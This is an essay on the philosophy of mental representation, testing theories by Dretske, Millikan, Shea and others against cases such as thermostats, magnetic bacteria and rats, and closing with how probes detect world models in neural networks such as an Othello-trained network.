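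Morgan thinks the psychologist Randy Gallistel has a better answer. On Gallistel's account, an inner system represents an outer one if there is a homomorphism between them, if causal connections maintain it, and if the inner system uses it to guide behaviour towards the outer one. This adds only the homomorphism to Dretske's account of receptors, and Morgan argues that every receptor has one. For example, the activity of a fruit fly's heat-sensitive neurons rises and falls with the temperature. Even an oil light on a dashboard, which has only two states, is a measuring instrument, though a less discriminating one than a fuel gauge.

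Morgan argues that requiring decoupling doesn't restore the difference, because some plants would meet the requirement. *Lavatera cretica* turns its leaves overnight to face the place where the sun will rise, and an internal clock lets it keep doing this for several days without sunlight. Morgan concludes that structural representations may well be representations, but that nothing about them is especially mental, so memory, planning and imagination must need something more.

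Facchin (2021) accepted much of this argument but drew the opposite conclusion. If receptors aren't representations, and some receptors meet Gładziejewski's conditions, then meeting those conditions isn't enough to make something a representation.

To get around the shuffling test, Facchin pointed to a similarity in timing. When a room goes from cold to warm to hot, the strip must pass through the corresponding states in the same order and at the same times, or the heater will come on at the wrong moment. Every working receptor therefore resembles its target in a way that matters. He then used robots to show that receptors can meet the other conditions. When one robot couldn't see a moving target, noisy activity in one of its touch receptors made it spin and look for the target. Another robot compared incoming signals with predicted ones, and the mismatch drove its motors.

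Facchin's most vivid example is a smoke alarm on the ceiling of a building where fires also produce a heavy, toxic smoke that stays near the floor, where the alarm can't detect it. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the fire burns and keeps the alarm ringing for a while afterwards. A longer fire produces both more charge and more heavy smoke, so the charge indicates the amount of heavy smoke even though that smoke never reaches the alarm. The engineer also adds a timer that silences the alarm unless a heat sensor confirms the fire. According to Facchin, the capacitor now meets all four conditions, but it is still only a battery that keeps the alarm ringing.

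The robots are less convincing than the alarm. The spinning robot behaves sensibly while its target is out of sight, but nothing inside it corresponds to where the target is. The timing argument is also weak, because saying that a receptor's states occur at the right times is hardly more than saying that the receptor works. The capacitor does keep track of something absent, and someone who agrees with Morgan could accept that it is a very small model of the smoke.

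### What Facchin withdrew

Facchin has since retracted part of his argument. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* (2024), distinguishes four things that philosophers had called structural representations:

| Type | What resembles the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Map | One object, through the relations between its parts | A map of Europe |
| Simulation | The steps of a computation | A program that tracks a shop's stock |
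| Space | The whole range of a device's possible states | A thermometer |
| Dynamics | The changes in a device's state over time | The sensor on a garage door |

He now says that he was wrong to treat receptors as structural maps. A map of Europe resembles Europe by itself, but no single reading on a thermometer has parts arranged like anything in the room. Only the whole range of readings, or the way they change, resembles the temperature.

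This undermines the 2021 argument, because Gładziejewski's conditions are conditions for being a map in this sense. The capacitor fails the first condition, since a given amount of charge has no parts that correspond to parts of the smoke. But Facchin still describes himself in the same paper as an anti-representationalist, and he still holds that all receptors resemble their targets in timing.

In *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, Maley gives a reason to doubt that maps and thermometers differ in kind. The height of the liquid in a thermometer rises with the temperature, and Maley argues that a map extends the same principle to more dimensions. But he deliberately leaves aside what makes anything a representation, so we can't use his account to decide whether a thermostat's strip represents anything.

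The distinction also matters for the rat example. A sequence of place cells is a series of states rather than one object with a fixed layout, like a map of Europe. The sequence takes a fraction of a second, much less time than the run, so it doesn't match the rat's journey moment by moment the way a garage-door sensor matches the arrival of cars. It seems closest to what Facchin calls a simulation, provided the brain's activity counts as computation. Anyone who calls it a map in his strict sense would need to find a single brain state whose parts are arranged like the arena.

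### Decoupling from the response

Ward lists six relations that philosophers have meant by "decoupling" or similar terms. In Gładziejewski's version, a state is weakly decoupled from its target if the target isn't currently affecting both the state and the part of the system that uses it, and strongly decoupled if the whole system has no causal contact with the target. The visitor planning a route at home is strongly decoupled from the city.

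The philosopher Kim Sterelny focused instead on the response. As Ward reports, his *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) describes an organism as having "response breadth" if it can respond in many ways to something it registers. A decoupled representation, in his sense, tracks some aspect of the world but doesn't have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. He was thinking of beliefs. If you believe there is milk in the fridge, you might make tea, leave milk off the shopping list or warn a guest with an allergy, depending on what else you want and believe.

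A state can be decoupled in one of these ways but not the other. The clock in *Lavatera* works without sunlight, but at a given hour its effect on the leaves is always the same. Circadian clocks often regulate several processes at once, but this isn't response breadth if the time alone determines what each process does. Conversely, a monkey looking at a piece of fruit stays in perceptual contact with it, but might eat it, hide it or leave it for later.

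Sterelny's kind of decoupling is a good answer to Ramsey's demand that representations explain something. Suppose a state in a rat's brain always makes it turn left. Saying that the state causes left turns describes everything it does, and it doesn't help to add that the state represents food on the left. Now suppose the state instead sends a hungry rat along whichever path to the food is open, leaves a well-fed rat where it is, and makes a rat with young carry the food back. These behaviors have little in common except the location of the food. If we say the state represents this location, we can predict what the rat will do in situations we haven't yet observed.

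### States that direct action

Some representations, such as maps and beliefs, describe how things are, while others, such as blueprints and assembly instructions, specify what to do. Ward argues that accounts of the job description have neglected the second kind. Her counterpart to a receptor is a trigger, a state that reliably causes one behaviour. When a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, for example, a muscle contracts, but she sees no reason to say that the firing represents the command to contract.

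In Ward's view, a state that directs action is a representation only if it meets two requirements. It must make a specific contribution to some outcome, so that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. It must also be able to bring about that outcome through different behaviours when conditions vary. Her main example is the brain activity that leads a monkey to grasp an object, which occurs in the premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movement. The same activity can produce different finger movements depending on the object's shape and the hand's starting position. Saying that this activity represents grasping explains why the monkey succeeds in so many different situations.

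The requirement of a specific contribution excludes the brain activity that keeps us balanced while we throw a ball. We couldn't throw without it, but it also contributes to almost everything else we do. To meet the requirement of different behaviours, a state only has to be able to produce them. Even if a monkey has only ever grasped things in one way, the brain activity behind its grasp is still a representation if it would have produced another grip after an injury to a finger.

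Ward contrasts her account with one she finds in the work of the philosopher Carolyn Price, on which a movement needs a representation behind it if it serves different functions on different occasions. A bacterium's flagellum, the whip-like tail that drives it through water, sometimes helps it find food and sometimes helps it escape danger. Ward thinks it would be absurd to conclude from this alone that the bacterium represents its goals, however simple it is inside. She asks instead whether one internal state can produce the same outcome by different means.

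Ward acknowledges an unsolved problem with her account. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. If we count these as two behaviours, the heart has two ways of circulating blood and seems to qualify as a representation. Ward suggests that the purpose of an explanation might determine how finely we divide behaviours. But then whether a state is a representation would depend on what scientists are trying to explain, which brings back the observer whom Ramsey's challenge seemed to have made unnecessary. Alternatively, the part of the system that uses the state might determine how finely to divide them, but she admits that this could turn out to be circular.

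### Verdicts on the six systems

Ramsey says that a doorstop doesn't represent the content "stop moving here". It also has no state that varies with its surroundings, so it isn't even a receptor.

The thermostat's strip is a standard example of a receptor that isn't a representation. Under Morgan's argument, it would be a structural representation with very few states, though not a mental one. It isn't a directive representation in Ward's sense, because the strip can warm the room in only one way, by switching on the heater.

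Ward agrees with van Gelder about Watt's governor. The arms control the valve, but only through one chain of mechanical parts, so they don't represent how far it should open. They also seem to be receptors for the engine's speed, and here Morgan would side with Bechtel.

The methylation level of *E. coli* is a receptor with a short memory. But it lacks response breadth, because its only effect on swimming is to change how often the cell tumbles. Its structure also doesn't match the layout of the cell's surroundings.

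The noughts-and-crosses table fails the shuffling test. We could put its rows in any order, and the program would still find the right one and print the same reply. Each row triggers one move. The table has no state that stands for a position and could lead to different moves depending on whether the program's goal was to win or lose.

The rat that takes the short cut is the only one of the six with a good claim to a structural representation. If it has a state that corresponds to the layout of the room, and would go astray if that layout were shuffled, it has a state model that does the job of a map. If it can also run through possible routes before it moves, as the place-cell sequences suggest, it has at least part of a transition model. Its drive to reach the food could also be a directive representation, since it leads the rat along the old route on one day and a new path on another.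 Facchin would still reject the word "representation", and Morgan would accept it but add that we have not yet explained why the rat's map is mental and a plant's clock is not.

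## Representation as function and possible error

Ramsey asked what a state does inside a system, while other philosophers ask what it is supposed to do and count it as a representation if it can fail by being wrong. Their theories are called teleosemantics, from the Greek word for purpose. These theories mostly concern state models, since their usual examples are states that stand for how things are now.

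The simplest causal theory of representation cannot explain error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* starts with this theory, on which a mental state represents whatever causes it. Suppose you glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down a street and take it for a cat. The paper caused your "cat" state, so on this theory the state represents cats or crumpled paper, and you made no mistake. The same reasoning would make any other mistake correct.

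An organ can have a biological function and fail to perform it. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because natural selection preserved earlier pineal glands for doing so. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is their function. A brain state with this kind of function can also fail to perform it, whether or not anyone observes the failure.

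### Dretske's account and Millikan's

Dretske began with indication. In his strictest definition, it isn't enough for a state $R$ to make a condition $C$ more likely. As long as certain background conditions hold, $R$ must guarantee $C$:

$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor only in a neighbourhood where nothing else rings doorbells. In Dretske's example, people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them, so the sound no longer indicates that anyone is at the door.

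Indication can't be wrong, because if $R$ indicates $C$, then $C$ is the case. Dretske therefore also required that the system came to use $R$ because $R$ indicated $C$, which gives $R$ the function of indicating $C$. If circumstances later change and $R$ occurs without $C$, $R$ is in error.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan looked instead at whatever uses the state, which she called its consumer. On her account, the state represents what had to be true for its use to help the consumer do its job in the past. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive. If only two slaps in ten come with real danger, the slap doesn't indicate danger in Dretske's sense, because the probability of danger given a slap is only 0.2. But diving protected beavers only on those two occasions, so for Millikan the slap means danger and the other eight are false alarms.

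Dretske's account depends on the information a state carried when the system acquired it, and Millikan's depends on the condition that made the state useful. The two accounts can therefore assign different contents to the same state, as they do in a much-discussed case from microbiology.

### The bacterium and the magnet

Some aquatic bacteria contain chains of tiny magnetic crystals, called magnetosomes. The chain turns the cell like a compass needle, and the cell swims along the line of the Earth's magnetic field. According to *Anomalous Magnetic Orientations of Magnetosome Chains in a Magnetotactic Bacterium*, this helps the bacteria find water with the right chemistry by reducing a three-dimensional search to a search along one line.

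Following the magnetic field lines works because they slope, except at the equator. In the northern hemisphere, a cell that follows them towards magnetic north also goes down, away from the oxygen near the surface. If the slope is 60°, a cell that swims 100 micrometres ends up about 87 micrometres deeper. In the southern hemisphere, the lines slope the other way, so the same cell moved there would rise about 87 micrometres for every 100 it swims, towards oxygen that may kill it. Reversing the field around the cell with a bar magnet has the same effect as moving it.

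Dretske was looking for what he called "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seems to be an example. But whether the magnet misrepresents anything depends on what its pull represents. The table lists three possibilities, along with a case in which someone reverses the magnet inside the cell.

| What the pull represents | Cell moved to the southern hemisphere | Field reversed by a bar magnet | Magnet inside the cell reversed |
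|---|---|---|---|
| Less oxygen this way | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The Earth's magnetic north is this way | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The local field points this way | Right | Right | Wrong |

Dretske admitted that his account didn't determine whether the magnet's function was to indicate the direction of the magnetic field or where there was less oxygen. The magnet may have spread because it indicated where there was less oxygen, but it did so only by indicating the direction of the field. A second detector wouldn't settle the question, because if the bacterium could also find deep water by its dimness, its internal state might have the function of indicating "the field points this way or the light is dimmer this way".

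Dretske's solution in 1986 was to require learning. An animal that can keep learning new signs of the same thing has no fixed list of signs that its state could represent instead. However, the philosopher Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops when the animal dies, so the list is complete by then. The requirement also implies that perceptual states an animal is born with can't be wrong. Dretske later dropped learning as a condition for having content, but kept it for content that explains behaviour.

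On Millikan's account, the first row is correct. Swimming where the magnet pointed helped the bacterium's ancestors only when it took them away from oxygen, so the pull represents the direction away from oxygen. The bacterium therefore gets a false message in all three cases. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* add that she came to treat the magnet and the beaver's slap as representations that both describe the world and direct action.

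This answer is clear, but the same reasoning can produce strange results. For Millikan, the visual state that makes a frog snap means frog food. But catching a fly helped the frog's ancestors only if the fly wasn't infected and no crow was about to eat the frog. Critics say the state should then represent these conditions too. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's account, the new state means that there are fewer snorf this way, not that something is red, although a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to look at a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. She replies that a state doesn't have to represent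 its cause, since a tortoise can think of something as food although it can't sense nutritional value directly.

Karen Neander's theory gives the more intuitive answer about the kimu. It says that a perceptual state represents what the perceptual system has the function of responding to. Red causes the kimu's state and the absence of snorf doesn't, so the state represents red. The theory also rules out the first row of the table for the bacterium, because a lack of oxygen never turned the magnet. Neander adds that if a system responds to something nearby as a means of responding to something further away, its state represents the more distant thing. This seems to favour the second row. The transplanted bacterium would then be right about magnetic north and would die because north no longer lies downwards.

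These disagreements are not about the physical facts. Oxygen is irrelevant to how the magnet turns the cell, but, as Millikan says, it has to be part of the explanation of why the bacteria have magnets.

The biology may also be more complicated than the philosophers' example. Researchers who sampled Salt Pond on Cape Cod in the summers of 2003 to 2005 found many bacteria that swim towards magnetic south when oxygen levels are high. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *magnetic misfits south seeking bacteria in the northern hemisphere* reports that this contradicts the accepted model, and Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* says that it raises doubts about what the behaviour achieves. For Millikan, what the magnet represents depends on what it achieved in the past, so biologists could show that philosophers have assigned these bacteria the wrong content.

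### Accepting that bacteria represent

If having the right function is enough for representation, then representations are everywhere in biology. Artiga accepts this in *Liberal Representationalism* (2016). On the version of teleosemantics he defends, a state is a representation if a sender has the function of producing it when some condition holds and a receiver has the function of responding to it. In the mating season, for example, a male stickleback attacks anything with a red belly, because rival males have red bellies. One part of its nervous system has the function of detecting the red, and another has the function of starting the attack, so the signal between them is a representation.

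Artiga also notes that scientists already talk this way. One textbook on vision describes the firing of receptors in the eyes as the visual system's first representation. He admits that this could be a figure of speech, so his main argument is that the best theories of representation imply that such states really are representations. In a later paper, he defends the same conclusion for internal states of animals, plants and bacteria. His examples include the Venus flytrap, which closes when an insect touches the hairs on its leaves.

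The philosophers Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla object that content adds nothing to our understanding of such cases, because biochemistry can explain how the magnetic bacterium moves, and calling its state true or false explains nothing further. As it stands, this argument would also count against human beliefs, since human brains presumably have a complete biochemical description too, yet nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs. But in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* (2019), Peter Schulte replies that Artiga has concentrated on the wrong argument, and that liberals still haven't met the explanatory challenge. They must show what we gain by describing the bacterium as representing oxygen, beyond what we learn from being told that the magnet turns the cell and that this used to take its ancestors away from oxygen.

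### Adding perceptual constancy

Burge holds that representation begins with perceptual constancy, the ability to track one property of an object while the signals reaching the senses vary. For example, a person walking towards you fills more and more of your visual field but doesn't seem to grow. Ward explains that, for Burge, perception represents things beyond the senses, while a state that only reflects what is happening at the sense organs registers information without representing anything.

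A light sensor shows the difference. The light that reaches it from a card depends on the illumination $E$ and on the fraction $\rho$ of light that the card reflects:

$$L = E\rho$$

A white card that reflects 90% of the light gives a reading of 90 under 100 units of illumination. A dark grey card that reflects 30% gives the same reading under 300 units. A device that responds only to $L$ can't tell these cards apart, and its reading changes whenever someone adjusts the lamp.

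If the device also has a second sensor that measures the illumination, and a circuit that divides the first reading by the second, it gives 0.9 for the white card and 0.3 for the grey one, however bright the lamp is. But it can now make a new kind of mistake. If a shadow falls on the second sensor but not on the card, that sensor might read 100 when the card is receiving 300. The grey card will then produce 90/100, or 0.9, and the device will treat it as white. The result is wrong about the card even though both sensors responded correctly to the light that reached them.

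This is a real difference between the two devices, but it doesn't completely solve Dretske's problem. A sceptic can say that the output represents only the ratio between the two sensors' readings, and that 90/100 is exactly right. To say that the output is wrong about the card, we still need to give the device the function of measuring cards. Constancy makes it more useful to describe the output as being about the object, particularly in an animal that can detect the same object in many ways, because the combinations of signals would be numerous and have nothing obvious in common except the object.

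A machine can also achieve constancy with just two sensors and a circuit that divides, which seems too little to separate minds from mere mechanisms. Burge himself says that constancy can't serve as an independent test because defining it requires the idea of representation, and he regards it as only roughly necessary and sufficient for perceptual representation. Schulte uses constancy to extend Neander's theory, so that the theory counts perception as representing objects rather than the light coming from them. In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar raises challenges to this approach from colour constancy and the chemistry of colour. Constancy therefore draws a principled boundary in that it picks out an ability with a clear use, but a system can have more or less of this ability, and the boundary covers only perception. A memory of where the food was, or a plan to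 fetch it, would need another test.

### Shea's task functions

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, applies a similar idea to whole behaviours. He starts with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. Something must also have stabilised the outcome, such as natural selection, learning from feedback, its contribution to the organism's survival, or deliberate design. A state inside the system has content if it stands in a useful relation to the world that helps explain how the system achieves the outcome. The state might correlate with a condition, for example, or its structure might match the structure of its target.

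A seedling needs sunlight, but it grows upwards by responding only to gravity, so on Shea's account it doesn't represent where the sun is. Similarly, a flower that closes at night because the temperature falls has only one way of detecting evening and doesn't represent it. If the flower also responds to light, it can close on a warm evening when temperature alone would have left it open. It then has a very simple task function, and Shea thinks it could well have states that represent the time of day. He says that magnetic bacteria have no representations, but allows that hormones and the immune system may involve them.

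We learn something from the content, which is an advantage over Artiga's view. If we know that a flower's state represents evening, we can see why falling temperature and fading light have the same effect, and why that effect helps the plant. The disadvantage is that adding one sensor can turn a system with no representations into one that has some. Shea describes a thermostat with a second sensor for sunlight, which can turn the radiator down before the sun has warmed the room. He thinks this thermostat has content, although the content explains little that a description of the wiring wouldn't. He can accept this because he requires only that content be the kind of property that supports such explanations, not that it be useful in every case. But this weakens his case against the liberals, who could say the same about the bacterium.

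Real magnetic bacteria also complicate the example. Those at Salt Pond respond to oxygen as well as to the field, so they have more than one input. Shea could reply that the magnet sets the line the cell swims along while the oxygen level affects which way it goes, so the two inputs are not two ways of detecting the same thing.

Shea's account also depends less on the distant past than older theories. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact duplicate of a living man, known as Swampman. On a strictly evolutionary theory, nothing in Swampman has a function, so he represents nothing, although he behaves like anyone else. Shea allows that helping an organism to stay alive can be enough to stabilise an outcome, so Swampman could soon have representations.

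### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan argues that the search for the one correct content is a mistake. On her deflationary view, a computational theory of vision specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes and how it does so. Theorists then add a gloss, an account of what the mechanism's states represent in the world, to show how the computation helps an organism with a task the theorists are interested in. The states are real and do the computing, but their contents depend partly on what theorists are trying to explain.

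The device with two light sensors fits this description well. Its circuit divides one number by another. We say it represents how much light the card reflects because we want to know how it sorts cards, but the same circuit could compare the pressures in two pipes. The frog fits too. An ecologist explaining how frogs feed themselves can say that the visual state means food, and a neuroscientist studying the retina can say that it means something small, dark and moving. On Egan's view, neither has to be mistaken. Unlike Dennett's intentional stance, her view concerns particular mechanisms inside a system.

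Shea takes the opposite view, that contents "are not in the eye of the beholder". A state's correlation with evening, the history that preserved the plant's behaviour, and the correlation's role in explaining that history would all be facts even if no one studied the plant. Realists can make a similar point about error, since a frog that keeps swallowing pellets will starve whatever anyone thinks its visual state represents.

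This reply shows that success and failure don't depend on the theorist, but it doesn't settle which failures are errors in representation. The starving frog has failed to feed itself, but its visual state was false only if that state meant food, and realists disagree about whether it did. Millikan would say the state was false, while Neander would say it was accurate if the pellet was small, dark and moving. Both have a definite rule, but no experiment on the frog would show which rule is correct. Egan's view is therefore most plausible where several contents fit the same mechanism and history. It is less plausible where a system has many ways of detecting one thing, because most of the alternative contents are awkward lists that explain little.

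### Verdicts on the six systems

The doorstop's designer gave it a function, and it can fail by slipping. But none of its states has the function of indicating anything, so slipping isn't an error in representation.

If design can provide functions, then on the liberal view the thermostat represents temperature. When a candle burns beneath the thermostat in a freezing room, Millikan's account implies that it misrepresents the room's temperature, since the heater fulfills its function only when the state of the strip matches that temperature. On an account like Neander's, the strip may correctly represent the temperature of the air beside it. The ordinary thermostat has no constancy, and with only one sensor it has no task function in Shea's sense either.

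Watt's governor is a similar case. Liberals can say that its arms represent the engine's speed, and misrepresent it if a jammed hinge holds them up after the engine has slowed. Burge's condition and probably Shea's would exclude the governor, because it registers speed in only one way.

On liberal accounts of representation, *E. coli* represents whether conditions are improving, and it is in error if an experimenter adds a useless chemical that its receptors respond to as if it were food. Its integral feedback lets it discount the background concentration, which looks a little like perceptual constancy, but it still tracks the concentration at its own surface. Shea does not count bacterial signalling as representation when it relies on a single cue of this kind. *E. coli* has several types of receptor, so his verdict depends on whether they count as different ways of detecting one distant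 condition.

The noughts-and-crosses table allows a kind of error. If a faulty key records a cross in the wrong square, the program will use a row that belongs to a different game, and a liberal could say that it has misrepresented the board. But the table fails the constancy condition, because when two orders of play lead to the same position, the program uses two separate rows, and nothing in it stands for that shared position.

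The rat that takes the short cut meets nearly all of these requirements, if it isn't just following a cue. It learned the food's location from feedback, it can head there from a new direction, and its memory helps explain why different movements lead to the same result. If someone secretly moves the food, the rat will arrive at an empty spot, and most realists would say its state model was wrong. Egan would agree that "the food is over there" is a good description of the rat's state, but would add that it is good because we want to explain how rats find food.

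## When a correspondence is too easy to find

Most theories of models rely on a correspondence between the inside of a system and the world. Conant and Ashby matched disturbances with actions, control engineers match changes in the world with changes in a controller, and Ramsey's maps share a layout with the places they represent. But someone who can choose the matching freely can find a correspondence between almost any two things, which would make almost anything a model of almost anything else.

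### A stone and a traffic light

Suppose a stone lies in the sun near a British traffic light. Once a minute we measure the stone's temperature and note the colour of the light. Afterwards we write down which went with which:

| Minute | Stone | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0° | Red |
| 2 | 20.1° | Red and amber |
| 3 | 20.3° | Green |
| 4 | 20.4° | Amber |

If we use this list to translate temperatures into colours, the stone goes through the light's colours in the right order, so it looks like a transition model of the light. If we paired the temperatures with the colours in reverse order, the stone would model a light that runs backwards. With another list, it could model the first four moves of a chess game. The correspondence comes entirely from the list, which we wrote after seeing what happened.

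The mathematician Max Newman used this kind of argument against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell had claimed that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related and not what they are like. Newman replied that any collection with enough members has any structure we like, as long as we can choose which relations to count. On Russell's view, we would then know only how many things the physical world contains.

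In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the argument against the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. He considered a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep altering it. We can therefore number its states over seven minutes from 1 to 7, define state *a* as "1, 3, 5 or 7" and state *b* as "2, 4 or 6", and say that the rock alternates between *a* and *b* as the machine does. The same method works for any machine that takes no input, so by Putnam's reasoning a rock runs every such program. Searle similarly argued that his wall could be running the word processor WordStar.

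### States that did not occur

The philosopher David Chalmers objected in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's rock matches only what the machine did on one occasion. The machine would go from A to B however it came to be in A, but our stone might never have reached "green" if a cloud had passed over. The matching also has to cover states that the machine could have entered but didn't. For every rule in the machine's description that takes it from P to Q, the system must be one that would move to a state matching Q if it were in a state matching P. Some critics had complained instead that "1, 3, 5 or 7" isn't a natural state, but Chalmers doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

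This repair excludes the stone as we described it, but Chalmers found the new requirement easy to meet. Some machines, such as a light on a fixed timer, take no input, so their states just follow one another. Anything that contains a clock and a dial can match every machine of this kind. The clock is a part that reliably goes through a series of different states, which we pair with the machine's sequence. The dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it, and we use its other settings to match any states the sequence leaves out. In a stone, radioactive decay might serve as the clock and marks on the surface as the dial.

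The correspondence is harder to find if the light has a button for pedestrians. What comes after green then depends on whether someone has pressed the button, and nothing in the stone depends on that. But a correspondence is still easy to find for a system that produces the right outputs if it also has a dial and records every input. Each possible history of inputs leaves the system in a different state, which we can pair with the state the machine would be in after the same history. Chalmers gives the example of a device that prints zero whatever number it receives. Another machine tests whether each number is prime and then prints zero either way. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first device counts as running the second machine's program.

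The same loophole applies to the noughts-and-crosses table, because it receives the full list of moves every time. We can pair each row with a position, even though the program never works one out. Chalmers was troubled that his definition might include giant lookup tables.

Chalmers's solution was to require matching parts as well as matching states. To match a machine with a thousand interacting components, a physical system must have a thousand separate regions that affect one another in the same way. A system with three parts could still match trivially if each part recorded the previous state of all three. But the records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times longer. Chalmers admitted that his definition wrongly includes such a system, but no real object could work this way.

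This is a good answer to Putnam and Searle about what it takes to run a program, but modelling something requires more. A clock with four states could match the traffic light's cycle without any connection to the light, like the watch that someone set by the town clock.

### Four conditions for neural networks

AI researchers face the same problem when they look for a model inside a neural network. One layer may contain hundreds of numbers, and the researchers have to choose how to translate them into facts about the world. In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed four conditions to rule out cases where the apparent model comes entirely from the translation. The conditions apply only to state models.

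Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The full state of the living room is $w$. A camera turns it into an image, $\alpha(w)$, and the first part of the network turns the image into internal activity, $f_1(\alpha(w))$. The robot's position on a simple floor plan is $\varphi(w)$. The network contains a model of this position if some function $g$ recovers it from the activity:

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

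If $g$ could be any function, this would be as empty as our list of temperatures and colours. So $g$ must come from a class of simple functions that the researcher specifies in advance. A common choice is linear functions, which multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. Researchers call a function trained for this purpose a probe. Chalmers saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states. Under this condition, researchers must draw a line themselves and say where it is, but the condition doesn't make that line objective.

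The model must also be learned, which means that no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Suppose a network receives the position of a weight bouncing on a spring, measured six times per bounce: 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, and so on. It learns to predict the next position, and a probe then recovers the weight's speed from the network's internal activity, although the network was never given the speed. Each new position is the last one minus the one before it, and any two successive positions are enough to calculate the speed, so the input already contained everything the probe found.

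The mathematician Floris Takens proved a general version of this. If a system has $n$ variables, then under mild conditions a run of $2n + 1$ measurements of a single quantity contains a possibly distorted copy of the whole system. The weight has two variables, position and speed, so five measurements are enough.

Word statistics raise the same difficulty. Some networks turn words into lists of numbers in which the difference between France and Paris is roughly the same as the difference between Japan and Tokyo. But simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough version of this pattern. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that the activity of language models contains a linear representation of geography. Li and colleagues think more work is needed to show that the models learned this representation, since it may already have been in the word statistics.

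Requiring the model to be learned rules out the thermostat, because the length of its strip directly follows the air temperature. It also rules out the noughts-and-crosses table. A square contains a cross if the player with crosses has chosen it, so a linear function can compute the whole board from the list of moves.

A model must also be emergent, meaning that no simple function can recover it from the output. A network trained to rate the mood of reviews needs information about mood to do its task, so that information does not meet the condition. Conant and Ashby's models fail it because they treat the regulator's action as the model. The integral controller also fails, because it can cancel a disturbance of 3 only by putting out −3, and changing the sign of that output gives the disturbance.

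Finally, the model must be causal, so that changing it changes what the network does. Otherwise the network may contain the information without using it. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found one neuron that indicated whether a review was favourable. The network wrote positive text when they held this neuron at one and negative text when they held it at zero. Li and colleagues require only that the model determine some aspect of the output that varies. This excludes a doorstop, whose output doesn't vary, but the neuron qualifies because it determines the tone of the text, even though it doesn't determine the next letter.

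The sentiment neuron also shows how much our conclusion about what a network has learned depends on which functions we count as simple. In this case, Li and colleagues count only functions that read off a single number, and no single character reveals the mood of a review. If we treated words as the input and allowed linear functions, a weighted count of words like "great" and "terrible" would probably recover much of the mood, and we might conclude that the network hadn't learned it.

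### Control tasks for probes

The four conditions rule out a lookup table for noughts and crosses, but they still allow some others. Othello is a better test. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs trapped between it and another disc of its own colour. Because a disc can change colour many times, a linear function can't compute the board from the moves.

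A table could list every possible Othello game and always give the same reply to the same position. It has one switch for each row, and the switch for the current game is on. A linear probe with a separate set of weights for each switch can always return the correct board. No linear function can compute this board from the moves, and the reply alone isn't enough to determine it. Turning on a different switch also changes the reply. The table therefore meets all four conditions, but only because the probe stores a board for every row.

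John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019. They train the same kind of probe on a control task, in which they give each word a random label. A probe can learn random labels only by memorising them, so they judge a probe by its selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If a probe tells nouns from verbs with 97% accuracy but learns random labels with 95% accuracy, its selectivity is only two points, and we learn little about the network from its success. The probe on our Othello table would do equally well with random boards, so its selectivity would be zero. Li and colleagues suggest a related control, which is to replace the first part of the network with a random function and see whether a probe can still find the model.

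### A network that learned Othello

Kenneth Li, lead author of the 2025 definition, had earlier led the best-known experiment on implicit world models. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network of the kind used in language models to predict the next move in Othello from the moves so far. They gave it neither the board nor the rules. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games.

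On new games, the network trained on random play predicted an illegal move as its first choice only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained one. Memorization alone can't explain the low error rate. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the network's error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

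They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates of at least 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. The untrained network serves as a control because the probes were equally powerful in both cases and only the network's training differed.

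To test whether the network used this board, the researchers altered its activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. For boards that can't arise in legal play, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. These impossible boards are the most convincing part of the experiment, because the network can't have learned what to do in them by remembering similar games.

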